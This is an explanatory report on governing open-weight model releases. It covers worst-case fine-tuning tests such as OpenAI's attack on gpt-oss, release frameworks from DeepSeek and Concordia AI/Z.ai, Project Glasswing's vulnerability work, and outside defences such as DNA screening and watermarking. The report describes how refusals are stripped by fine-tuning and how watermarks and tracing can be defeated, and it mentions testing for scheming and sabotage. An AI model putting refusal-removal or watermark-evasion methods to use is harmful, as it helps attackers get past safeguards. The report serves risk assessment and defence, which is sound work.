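A study by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI helped the company decide to release gpt-oss in August 2025. They took the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, and tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who has technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but can't build a comparable model from scratch.

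They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. It kept its general ability. For biology, they trained it to search the web as it reasoned and gave it specialist questions, including some from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The model was furthest behind human experts at spotting mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had o3, another OpenAI model, insert errors into existing protocols for the model to find.

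They compared the result with a version of o3 that had no refusals and with three open models, which they used as published.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten know-how | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on making a biological weapon | Worse | No clear difference |
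| Errors in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

The published gpt-oss scored zero on the long-answer test because it refused the questions. After malicious fine-tuning, it beat the human experts, who scored about 20%, but it still did worse than the experts on questions about errors in protocols.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

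The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. The case for release therefore depended on OpenAI being right about o3. The margin may have been thin, since OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology a month earlier.

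The training improved hacking much less. Wallace and colleagues used 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a program or file to find hidden text. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, possibly by chance. No model succeeded in any of five simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused a task in these tests, so the training had no refusals to remove. Web access hardly helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

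An attacker can also retry after a failure. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws at home, but so many failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

OpenAI had cut several of gpt-oss's biology datasets by about half, but the study found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and no such cut. This suggests that developers shouldn't count mild data filtering as a safeguard. It doesn't contradict the results of *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the data is a much milder step than removing it.

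### Inkling without its refusals

Thinking Machines ran a similar test before it published Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. It fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested their knowledge and practical ability in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company reports that these versions gave no new help with such tasks and were comparable to existing open models.

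Four outside organisations also tested Inkling. Among them, FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in hacking and weapons, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. None of the four found that the model would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open models. Outside testing has an advantage over testing by the developer alone, because a company that wants to release a model has a reason to stop looking once the results are reassuring.

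Thinking Machines gives no scores, so readers can't tell how close the comparisons were. Its fine-tuning, as described, covers only the first part of OpenAI's procedure, the removal of refusals. Wallace and colleagues got most of their gains in biology from removing refusals and training the model to use a web browser. If Thinking Machines did no similar browser training, an attacker who did might elicit more capability from Inkling than the company found.

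### What a worst-case test can establish

A developer would like to know the most dangerous thing that anyone could make from the weights θ:

worst case = the highest value of capability(attack(θ)) over all possible attacks

A test gives the highest value among the attacks the testers tried. Apart from measurement error, this is a lower bound on what people could extract, because somebody else may find a better attack. Tse and colleagues describe simulated tampering as a source of upper bounds, but the result is a reasonable ceiling only for attackers with less skill, data and computing than the testers had. OpenAI's study is strong by that standard, since few criminals have its training methods or a million dollars for computing, though some governments do.

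Even that ceiling applies only to the date of the test, because the tools used with the weights keep improving after release. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss fairly basic tools, and they note that setups that divide the work among several AI agents have done better elsewhere. They also tried, without success, to train the model on a stronger model's solutions to hacking puzzles. That stronger model was a precursor of o3, and an attacker today could use a far better one.

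They did not try one obvious attack, continued pretraining on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They acknowledge that this might have increased harmful capabilities more than reinforcement learning did, because many of those capabilities depend on knowledge. Most of their tests were also harmless stand-ins for steps in a real attack, and a model may be good at the steps without being able to help anyone carry out the whole attack.

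Few developers could run a study like this for every release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that the computing needed for fine-tuning attacks makes it hard to test the thousands of models on sites such as Hugging Face. Tse and colleagues suggest matching the effort to the model's ability. A release more capable than the best closed models would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, one that equals them would get standardised tests, and one well below them would need only simplified tests.

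Proportional testing is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but a model well below the frontier can still be dangerous. Any model above a fixed level of ability should therefore get the full tests, no matter how far ahead the frontier has moved.

### Marginal risk

Both companies based their decisions largely on marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the model − expected harm if it doesn't

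If criminals can already download an equally useful model, releasing another gives them little, and withholding it deprives honest users of something they want. Tse and colleagues agree that a release adds little risk if it only duplicates what is already cheap and accessible, but they say most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what is already available.

The comparison is hard to make fairly. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be more dangerous but didn't do the same to the three open rivals, because repeating the work on each would have taken too many resources. This probably overstated gpt-oss's danger relative to theirs, which is the safer error when deciding whether to release a model.

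Comparing an open release with a closed model is more problematic. Wallace and colleagues used o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. But an ability available only through a hosted model with safeguards isn't yet freely available to criminals, so publishing weights with the same ability can add a lot of risk. Closed models are more useful for judging how dangerous a given score is, which is how OpenAI used its earlier assessment of o3.

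Test scores also don't measure everything a release changes. A model can score no higher than its rivals and still make harm easier because it runs on cheaper hardware or is simpler to fine-tune. Thinking Machines says it considered this for Inkling, which handles text, images and audio and is designed for customisation.

Developers sometimes argue that if they don't release a model, somebody else soon will. If a comparable open model would otherwise appear in five months, releasing now adds roughly five months of exposure, which may be tolerable. But the five months depend on what other developers decide, and they may be reasoning the same way. If each assumes that the others will release, every release looks harmless, even when it helps make that assumption true.

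### Small steps and a moving baseline

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an amateur who uses the best open model has a 10% chance of completing some dangerous project. Every developer follows a rule that a new release may raise this chance by no more than 2 percentage points over the best open model of the day. Ten releases follow, each adding 1.5 points:

10% + 10 × 1.5% = 25%

Each release became part of the baseline for the next, so the amateur's chance rose to two and a half times what it was without anyone breaking the rule.

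Wallace and colleagues recognised this weakness in their argument and urge developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of open releases could bring it to a high or critical level even if no single release adds much. Tse and colleagues recommend periodically reviewing whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release.

Either of two changes would have stopped the drift in the example. Developers could keep comparing new models with the same old one, so that the rule's 2-point limit applied to all ten releases together. Or they could set a limit on the amateur's total chance, say 15%, and stop releasing models once it was reached. Better outside defences would be a reason to raise that limit, but a rival's release would not.

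But once one developer releases a model that exceeds an absolute limit, withholding a similar model does little good, because attackers already have the first. The limit matters most for whichever developer would cross it first, so it works only if all the leading developers accept it.

### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The policy tries to combine relative and absolute tests, and covers cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company assigns each model a separate level in each area instead of using an overall ranking. An overall ranking can hide the fact that a model with a mediocre average is the most dangerous one available in biology.

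| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, mitigations and committee approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin |

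A red line is an outcome the company regards as unacceptable, and the analysis estimates how close the model comes to it after all precautions. At L2, according to 程, DeepSeek must also consider a staged release and prefer mitigations that still work once the weights are public. DeepSeek estimates the risk the model adds both on its own and cumulatively, which addresses the problem of small steps, at least on paper. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if the remaining risk is too high, the company can pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

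The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as safety, legal affairs and product. It can invite outside experts when necessary (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). DeepSeek also promises to keep the people who test models organisationally independent of those who manage releases. Even so, the final decision rests with employees of a company that gains from releasing its models, and 刘 doubts whether such promises will hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

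ChinaTechNews points to two further weaknesses. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and it doesn't commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin. Outsiders will be able to check the summary of the tests and the reasons for release in each model's documentation, but they may not be able to tell whether the margin for an L3 model was wide or very narrow.

The tests may be too mild. DeepSeek will remove its hosted service's guardrails when it tests each model it plans to publish, which is better than testing the hosted product. But the model still has its refusals, and neither 程 nor 刘 mentions any attempt to remove them or to train the model to be more dangerous. OpenAI's published gpt-oss scored zero on the long-answer biology test even without a hosted filter. A test that removes only the filters could similarly understate how dangerous a model could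 become.

The boundary between L1 and L2 also depends on other companies. When a rival publishes a more dangerous model, DeepSeek's next one may drop to L1 and need no red-line analysis. This doesn't restart the drift in the invented example, because L1 models can't raise the highest level of danger among open models. But it lets the least careful developer decide how dangerous a model others can publish with only a standard assessment.

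### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Tse and colleagues start from the danger to society instead of a ranking of models. They ask where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a capable holder of the weights could get out of it, and how well society could withstand the harm. If the first three factors together exceed society's ability to withstand the harm, the model has crossed a threshold. Whether the same weights are acceptable could therefore change from year to year.

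The answers put a model into one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights, but only if the risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or open the model in stages. In the red zone, it suspends the release. If a model whose weights are already public turns out to belong in the red zone, only measures outside the model can help.

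Tse and colleagues set stricter testing requirements than DeepSeek appears to. They treat fine-tuning attacks as a necessary test before release and want auditors to have full access to the weights. They also ask developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever the training data, tools or form of release changes substantially. But they call for a holistic judgement and give no formula for combining their four considerations, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones, and a developer eager to release could nearly always argue for the green zone.

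Both schemes treat openness as a matter of degree. Özcan and colleagues had proposed a similar scheme, in which access widens in tiers as a developer demonstrates safety.

### Opening a model in stages

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is the framework's main example of opening a model in stages. After vetted security partners tested the model, Z.ai widened access and offered it through its hosted service, then published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.ai helped write the framework, so the framework's praise of this release isn't independent.

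The two-week delay could give defenders a head start, perhaps long enough to fix a few serious flaws, but many hospitals and small companies take longer than that to install a fix. The delay also could not make the published safeguards harder to remove.

Thinking Machines proposes a longer series of steps, with hosted fine-tuning between ordinary hosted access and open weights. Hosted fine-tuning would let vetted defenders build their own tools while the company monitors use and can revoke access. Thinking Machines cites the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, who fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.

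Hosted fine-tuning is riskier than ordinary access, as Thinking Machines acknowledges, because customers can change the model and not just its prompts. Tse and colleagues note that hosted fine-tuning can override safeguards even on closed models. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this step. Still, hosted fine-tuning gives many users most of what they want from open weights, and the developer can withdraw it.

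Each stage is supposed to give the developer evidence about whether to go further. A trial can show how ordinary customers misuse the model and whether defenders find it helpful. But it is poor evidence about serious attackers, who have good reason to behave well while the developer is watching and wait until they can download the weights. A trial without incidents therefore can't replace testing the model with a fine-tuning attack.

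How long to wait before release depends on the harm a mistake would do. Holding back a safe model delays its benefits by some months, while publishing a dangerous one can't be undone. Thinking Machines concludes that a developer should choose the most open option the evidence supports at each step. It hasn't yet specified what evidence would justify or stop each move toward openness.

### One model under both schemes

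A hypothetical company tests its new model, Heron, without hosted filters, then tests it again after its engineers have fine-tuned it to be more dangerous. The scores are invented, and higher scores mean greater dangerous ability.

| Risk area | Strongest open rival | Heron without filters | Heron after hostile fine-tuning | Leading closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 50 | 56 | 60 | 80 |
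| Chemistry and biology | 50 | 42 | 55 | 70 |
| Harmful manipulation | 60 | 51 | 52 | 65 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 30 | 30 | 55 |

Under DeepSeek's policy, Heron is L2 in cyberattack whichever test the company uses, but its level in biology depends on the test. When tested without filters, Heron scores below the open rival in biology and is L1, so the company might analyse only cyberattack against its red lines. When tested after hostile fine-tuning, it scores above the rival and is L2. If the analysis shows that the remaining risk is acceptable and the committee approves, the company can publish the weights.

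Under Tse and colleagues' proposal, the company would start with Heron's scores after hostile fine-tuning. Suppose a professional team could use Heron to attack hospitals, many of which are slow to update their software. The company might then put Heron in the yellow zone, give it to vetted security firms, and offer hosted access while it decides whether to release the weights. Heron would stay out of the green zone until hospitals were better prepared or new evidence showed that the danger was smaller than it had seemed.

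A month later, a rival publishes an open model that scores 65 in cyberattack and 60 in biology. Heron's weights haven't changed, but under DeepSeek's policy it would now be rated L1 in every area. Under the other framework, its marginal risk has fallen, but the hospitals are as badly prepared as before. Releasing Heron would probably do little extra harm now, so DeepSeek's scheme gives the more realistic answer for this model. The other framework better reflects that the overall situation has become worse. A developer could get both benefits by requiring a red-line analysis whenever a fine-tuned model exceeds a fixed score, regardless of what its rivals have published.

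### What a thief would get

The fine-tuned scores would be just as useful if the company never published Heron. A thief could fine-tune the weights the same way the company's engineers did, so the same test estimates how much harm a theft could cause. The company can use that estimate to decide how much to spend on protecting the weights and which models to protect first.

A thief who already has the strongest open model would gain up to 30 points in cyberattack by stealing the leading closed model (80 compared with 50), and possibly more after fine-tuning. Publishing Heron would have given attackers only 10 points. By this measure, the theft of a frontier model could add far more risk than the open releases that these schemes regulate. So when DeepSeek rates a model L3 and keeps it on its own servers, the rating should be a reason to strengthen security there.

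A closed developer that offers hosted fine-tuning can also use the tests to learn what a customer could train its model to do if monitoring failed. It can repeat the tests as attackers' methods improve, then tighten its filters or withdraw the model if the results get worse. An open developer can repeat the tests as well, but can only warn people about the results.

Worst-case testing creates a new danger because it leaves the testers with a deliberately harmful model. OpenAI didn't release the weights of the gpt-oss version it fine-tuned for this testing. A developer that keeps such a model has to guard it at least as carefully as the original, since a thief wouldn't need to do the fine-tuning that made it harmful.

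## Defences outside the model

If a model turns out to be dangerous after its weights are public, the developer can't withdraw it. Other people can still obstruct anyone who uses it to do harm, because doing harm usually takes more than reading the model's answers. A hacker has to get into a network, and someone making a virus has to obtain DNA. Whoever defends the network or sells the DNA can stop them without knowing which model they used or whether its weights were open, closed or stolen.

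Tse and colleagues count such measures towards societal resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm done with AI and recover from it. Their value depends on how the chances of the separate steps combine:

chance of harm = chance of step 1 × chance of step 2 after step 1 × chance of step 3 after steps 1 and 2 × …

Suppose an attack has four steps and each succeeds 80% of the time. The whole attack succeeds about 41% of the time. If a defence cuts one step's success rate to 20%, the total falls to about 10%. Even if a model made the other three steps certain to succeed, the total would rise only to 20%. But the attacker can try again, or use the model to look for a way around the difficult step.

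### Steps in a cyberattack

| Attacker's step | Defence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw in some software | Find the flaw first and write a fix (a patch) | Too few people to check reports and write patches |
| Build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw | Install the patch before the exploit is ready | Many owners update late |
| Break in and move through the network | Strict default settings, multi-factor logins, logs and alarms | Somebody has to act on the alarm |
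| Steal, alter or destroy data | Backups and a practised recovery plan | Backups can't make stolen data private again |

A patch protects only the people who install it, and publishing one can initially help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 built its Firefox exploits this way, so people now have less time to update than when this work needed a specialist.

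Many owners don't know they have a vulnerable program. They rely on scanning software, which can recognise a flaw only after the scanner's maker writes a detection rule for it. Cogent's *Glasswing's First Month* examined 69,159 flaws published since January 2025 and found that 55.7% of the critical ones never got one. Cogent is a security vendor and benefits if the problem looks serious, so the figure needs independent checking.

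The later defences don't depend on any one patch, but they are the hardest to judge from tests like AISI's, which measure only how far a model gets when nobody is monitoring what it does.

### Project Glasswing

While the best closed models are ahead of open ones, their developers can give defenders access to them. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

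Some of the flaws were very old. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had existed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The maintainers had fixed both before Anthropic announced them.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first progress report, states that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. In October, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported Anthropic's count of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic thinks this is an undercount because only some partners answered its survey.

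Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until it is fixed, and there is no comparable total for the partners' fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own software quietly, so outsiders can't count those fixes. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details.

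Outsiders can check more of Anthropic's own search for vulnerabilities in open-source software, because the company publishes a running count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
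| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but the backlog also grew, because Anthropic reported about six and a half new flaws between the two dates for every one that maintainers patched. The queue of candidate flaws waiting for review before they can be reported is even longer. Claude models had produced 37,966 candidates by November, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them.

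The firms confirmed 94.2% of those as real. That rate overstates the project's success, since Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Claude also tends to overrate severity. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws.

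Garrity's employer, the security firm VulnCheck, gave a harsher assessment in November. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, including 15 since early September. These counts probably miss many repairs because they come from Anthropic's public ledger, which withholds most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends. The dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same two months.

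VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be true, but a project that gets flaws fixed before attackers find them would produce the same low number.

### Repair time and the open models' lag

In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview at two weeks. That average covers only finished repairs, and maintainers had then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. The programme was only six weeks old, so the average leaves out all the slow repairs. It therefore doesn't show that maintainers can patch most serious flaws within the four to seven months by which AISI found open models trailing closed ones.

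In November, almost seven months after the launch and at the far end of AISI's range, 88% of the reported open-source flaws had no known patch. GLM-5.3 could already build complete exploits by then. Some of the reports were only days old and some fixes go unannounced, so 88% overstates the problem. But Anthropic's count of patches includes fixes that many users haven't installed.

The usual disclosure rules alone take up much of the lead. Researchers customarily give a developer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. If the developer takes all 90, a four-month lead leaves about one month for everyone to install the patch, and a seven-month lead leaves about four. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day period for serious flaws from January 2027. The shorter period will hurry developers who have the staff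 to respond, but it could expose users of projects that can't keep up, and it won't shorten the wait for candidate flaws to be reviewed.

Patching speed depends heavily on who owns the code. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. Open-source fixes usually need volunteers, some of whom asked Anthropic to slow down.

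Anthropic has tried to ease this. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a scanner that sends reports straight to projects that ask for them, without human review. The reports arrive sooner, but the maintainers have to check them. By November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor flaws. They had not yet assessed the other nine. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in further credits for open-source security. Credits buy help from a model, which can draft a patch, but a person still has to check that the patch doesn't introduce a new flaw.

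So far, early access has probably given large companies useful protection, but volunteer projects much less. More reviewers and paid time for maintainers would narrow that gap more than finding more flaws would.

### Steps towards a biological attack

Someone who wants to release a dangerous virus needs a design, the DNA for it, a laboratory to turn the DNA into working virus, and a way to spread it. A language model can give advice at each stage, but it can't supply the DNA. Most laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, so the order is a natural place to intervene.

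In synthesis screening, a company that makes DNA to order compares each requested sequence with known sequences from dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. A human expert reviews close matches and can ask what the DNA is for. Many large companies screen voluntarily. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. A buyer who expects to be refused will look for a company outside the group.

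Membership doesn't guarantee that screening works. In 2023 researchers at MIT sent 38 suppliers disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 filled them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft used freely available AI tools to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins on a computer, and found that screening software often missed the new versions. As in Glasswing, but on a smaller scale, AI helped reveal a weakness and defenders worked on a fix before it was made public, in this case the team and the software's makers. The updated programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to function.

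Buyers can still get round screening, mostly through gaps in coverage. They can pose as legitimate scientists, use a supplier that doesn't check, or make short pieces of DNA on a laboratory machine. Mandatory screening would deal with the careless suppliers, and Tse and colleagues cite it as an example of how a society can become more resilient. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) also calls for stricter checks on synthesis orders. It suggests that AI safety institutes exchange information with specialist bodies, such as the scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, so that both learn of new dangers early.

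Production is harder to supervise, because making a virus takes much the same equipment as making a vaccine. Practical skill is still an obstacle, and even OpenAI's deliberately harmful version of gpt-oss lacked some of it. Better models will probably weaken this accidental protection.

If an attacker gets as far as releasing a virus, surveillance decides how soon anyone notices. Health authorities can look for unusual illness in hospitals and for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage. Early warning matters because infections multiply. If cases double every four days, an alarm that comes 12 days sooner finds one-eighth as many people infected:

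2^(−12/4) = 1/8

Treatments and vaccines take longer to develop and distribute than software fixes. The first Covid-19 vaccine approved in Britain was exceptionally fast, and approval still came almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Masks, clean indoor air and isolation are useful in the meantime because they work even when people know little about the virus. Because of this delay, stopping an order for dangerous DNA matters more in biology than any single barrier does in cyber.

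### Hosting platforms, cloud companies and tracing

Some measures apply to the model but don't depend on its developer. People usually download open weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or ModelScope. A platform can remove a dangerous version, ask users to identify themselves, or warn others about what it sees. Tse and colleagues regard platforms and the companies that run models for others as the main means of control left after a release.

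Platforms have not stopped people from sharing models without safeguards. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss appeared after its release. Taking them down would inconvenience casual users, but anyone with a copy could rename it, upload it elsewhere or pass it on directly. Tse and colleagues add that a licence's restrictions on use often get lost when somebody uploads an altered version.

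Cloud companies have more control over who uses the largest models, because most people who want to run a model as big as Kimi K3 have to rent powerful machines. They can check their customers and close an account after a complaint, but they can't easily tell a criminal's use of a model from a hospital's without reading private data. A determined customer can also rent through a front company or in a country with looser rules, and someone with enough money can buy the machines. Smaller models may not need to run in the cloud at all.

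Tracing is meant to show where a model or a text came from. For models, researchers can compare weights to work out which model a variant was derived from, or hide an identifying pattern in the weights before release. Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat both methods with effort, though the methods still make anonymous misuse harder. These methods would mainly help investigators after an incident.

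For text, a common kind of watermark secretly divides the vocabulary in two and nudges the model towards the favoured half. Suppose each half is equally common in ordinary writing. A passage of 200 words would then contain about 100 favoured ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. If a passage has 140, its distance from the expected number is:

(140 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 5.7 standard deviations

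A company hosting a model can watermark its text as the model writes, adding a statistical pattern too strong to put down to chance. Someone with the weights can leave that step out, and fine-tuning can remove a watermark that the developer has trained into the weights. Rewriting the text also weakens the watermark. Text without a watermark may therefore still have come from a model, though finding one is good evidence that it did.

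Even without tracing, developers of closed models can learn something about how open ones are misused. If criminals try a new kind of fraud on a hosted service, others are probably trying it on private copies of open models too. Tse and colleagues suggest sharing warnings about such attempts, which takes few resources and doesn't require anyone to control the weights.

### Open weights in defenders' hands

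Defenders worry about open models but also use them. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Mozilla, signed NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on 24 July 2026. They accept that a developer loses control of released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models of similar ability to those of attackers, who will use advanced AI anyway, and that many teams examining the same model will find more of its faults. They also warn that relying on a few closed models leaves everyone exposed when one of them fails.

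Three days later, NVIDIA and many other firms founded the Open Secure AI Alliance to build shared defensive tools. Their best example is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 when closed models refused to help investigate the break-in. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* reports that investigators ran the model on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and contain the attack. This also kept sensitive logs in-house.

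Both camps have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gains from every model that needs its chips, while Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, sells access to closed models. Google and OpenAI signed, though they also sell mostly closed models. Amodei objects that release is irreversible.

Critics of the defensive argument add that an attacker needs one gap, while defenders must reach everyone. Suppose each of a company's 500 machines has a 1% chance of lacking some important patch. The chance that at least one lacks it is:

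1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

A capable open model helps both a company and its attacker look for a vulnerable machine. The attacker can use the results at once, whereas the company has to test and install a fix. Across a whole country, many organisations won't have started this work. Thinking Machines, which belongs to the Alliance, concedes that an open model could speed up attacks on large numbers of unpatched systems.

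The odds change once the attacker is inside. Taking over AISI's simulated company network requires 32 steps. If a real network had a 5% chance of noticing each one, and the chances were independent, it would catch the intruder in about four attempts out of five:

1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%

Here the attacker has to avoid every mistake, because the defender needs only one alarm, provided somebody is there to respond. A bank may have someone on duty all night, but a village clinic probably doesn't.

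The Hugging Face case is a strong argument against banning open weights, but a weaker one for publishing the newest frontier model, because GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models and was still good enough. Closed developers can also remove some of the difficulty for defenders by approving them in advance. Anthropic expanded a scheme in October that blocks fewer requests from vetted teams, in three tiers. The Hacker News reports that on one set of 50 simulated hacking tasks, the filters blocked all 50 for ordinary customers, 46 for the defensive tier and none for teams authorised to carry out test attacks. This access doesn't help a company that first applies during an emergency or can't send its logs to a supplier. An open model a few months behind the frontier meets that need, and the delay gives defenders some time to use the latest model first.

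### Persuasion

Some harms give outsiders a much better chance to intervene than others. In a fraud, the criminal eventually has to move money. A bank in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone had taken over a customer's email account and made deceptive phone calls. A campaign to mislead voters requires neither a transfer nor a DNA order. Someone can generate the messages on a private computer and post them through ordinary accounts, and the harm is done when people believe them.

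Social media companies can look for networks of fake accounts, but they have to judge the accounts by their behaviour, because the text may be indistinguishable from human writing. Labels on AI-generated content would help if they were reliable, but Tse and colleagues warn that people who run open models can produce text, images and video without them. They recommend teaching the public to check facts and recognise manipulation, which could make campaigns less effective but would take years to reach everyone and wouldn't block any particular message. Nobody has yet found a step outside the model where a check would stop most of the harm from persuasion.

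## Dividing research across open and closed futures

A funder with a limited budget has to compare defences that work in very different ways, so the table covers the same four questions for each one.

| Intervention | Where it acts | Who can switch it off, and at what cost | Which weight holders it works on | Needed before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks, filters, usage logs and bans | Point of serving | Any host, for nothing | Well-meaning ones, and careless ones if it is the default | No |
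| Security of the weights | Developer's own systems | A thief who breaks in, at unknown cost | Stops hostile people from becoming weight holders | Yes, and no use for that model afterwards |
| Refusal training | Weights | Any weight holder, very cheaply | Well-meaning ones, though ordinary fine-tuning can erode it | Yes |
| Trained values | Weights | A weight holder who wants them gone, at a largely untested cost | Well-meaning ones and some careless ones | Yes, though a capable holder can add more later |
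| Data filtering | Training data | A weight holder with the missing text and some skill, cheaply on small models | All except hostile ones with that text and skill | Yes, before pretraining |
| Removable modules | Pretraining and weights | As for data filtering, once the developer deletes the module | As for data filtering | Yes, before pretraining |
| Unlearning and tamper-resistant training | Weights | A capable weight holder, usually cheaply | Well-meaning and careless ones; delays hostile ones briefly | Yes |
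| Published interpretability findings | Researchers' knowledge | Nobody | Any who use them, attackers included | No |
| Interpretability audits | Developer's decisions and repairs | The developer, by ignoring the result | Depends on the repair | Yes |
| Live probes | Point of serving | Any host, for nothing | Well-meaning ones, and careless ones if it is the default | No |
| Worst-case tests and release rules | Developer's decision | The developer, or a rival that publishes a similar model | All, if the developer withholds the weights | Yes |
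| Software fixes | Outside world | Owners, by not installing them | All | No, but sooner is better |
| DNA screening | Outside world | A buyer who finds a supplier that doesn't screen | All other buyers | No |
| Watermarks and tracing | Point of serving or weights | A weight holder, with some effort | Mostly careless ones | Only for marks in the weights |

### Work that falls on both sides

For rough planning, this list divides into hosted controls, which lose most of their value once the weights spread, and durable work, which keeps its value. However, interpretability and trained values each belong in both groups.

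An interpretability project may produce a published method, which anyone can keep using, or a live probe, which protects people only where the model's host runs it. A grant-maker therefore has to ask what a project will produce and who could use it.

Trained values do little to prevent misuse, but they help more against loss of control because most operators would want to keep them. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an online essay, argues that good behaviour taught in pretraining may be harder to remove than behaviour taught later, and that even this would be an improvement, given how easily current safeguards can be removed. So far, experiments support the claim about pretraining only for ordinary fine-tuning, not for determined attacks.

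Interventions that stay useful in both futures also differ in how long they last. A fix that a hospital has installed protects it whichever model an attacker uses, but an attacker can often undo unlearning within a few hundred training steps.

### An allocation model with invented numbers

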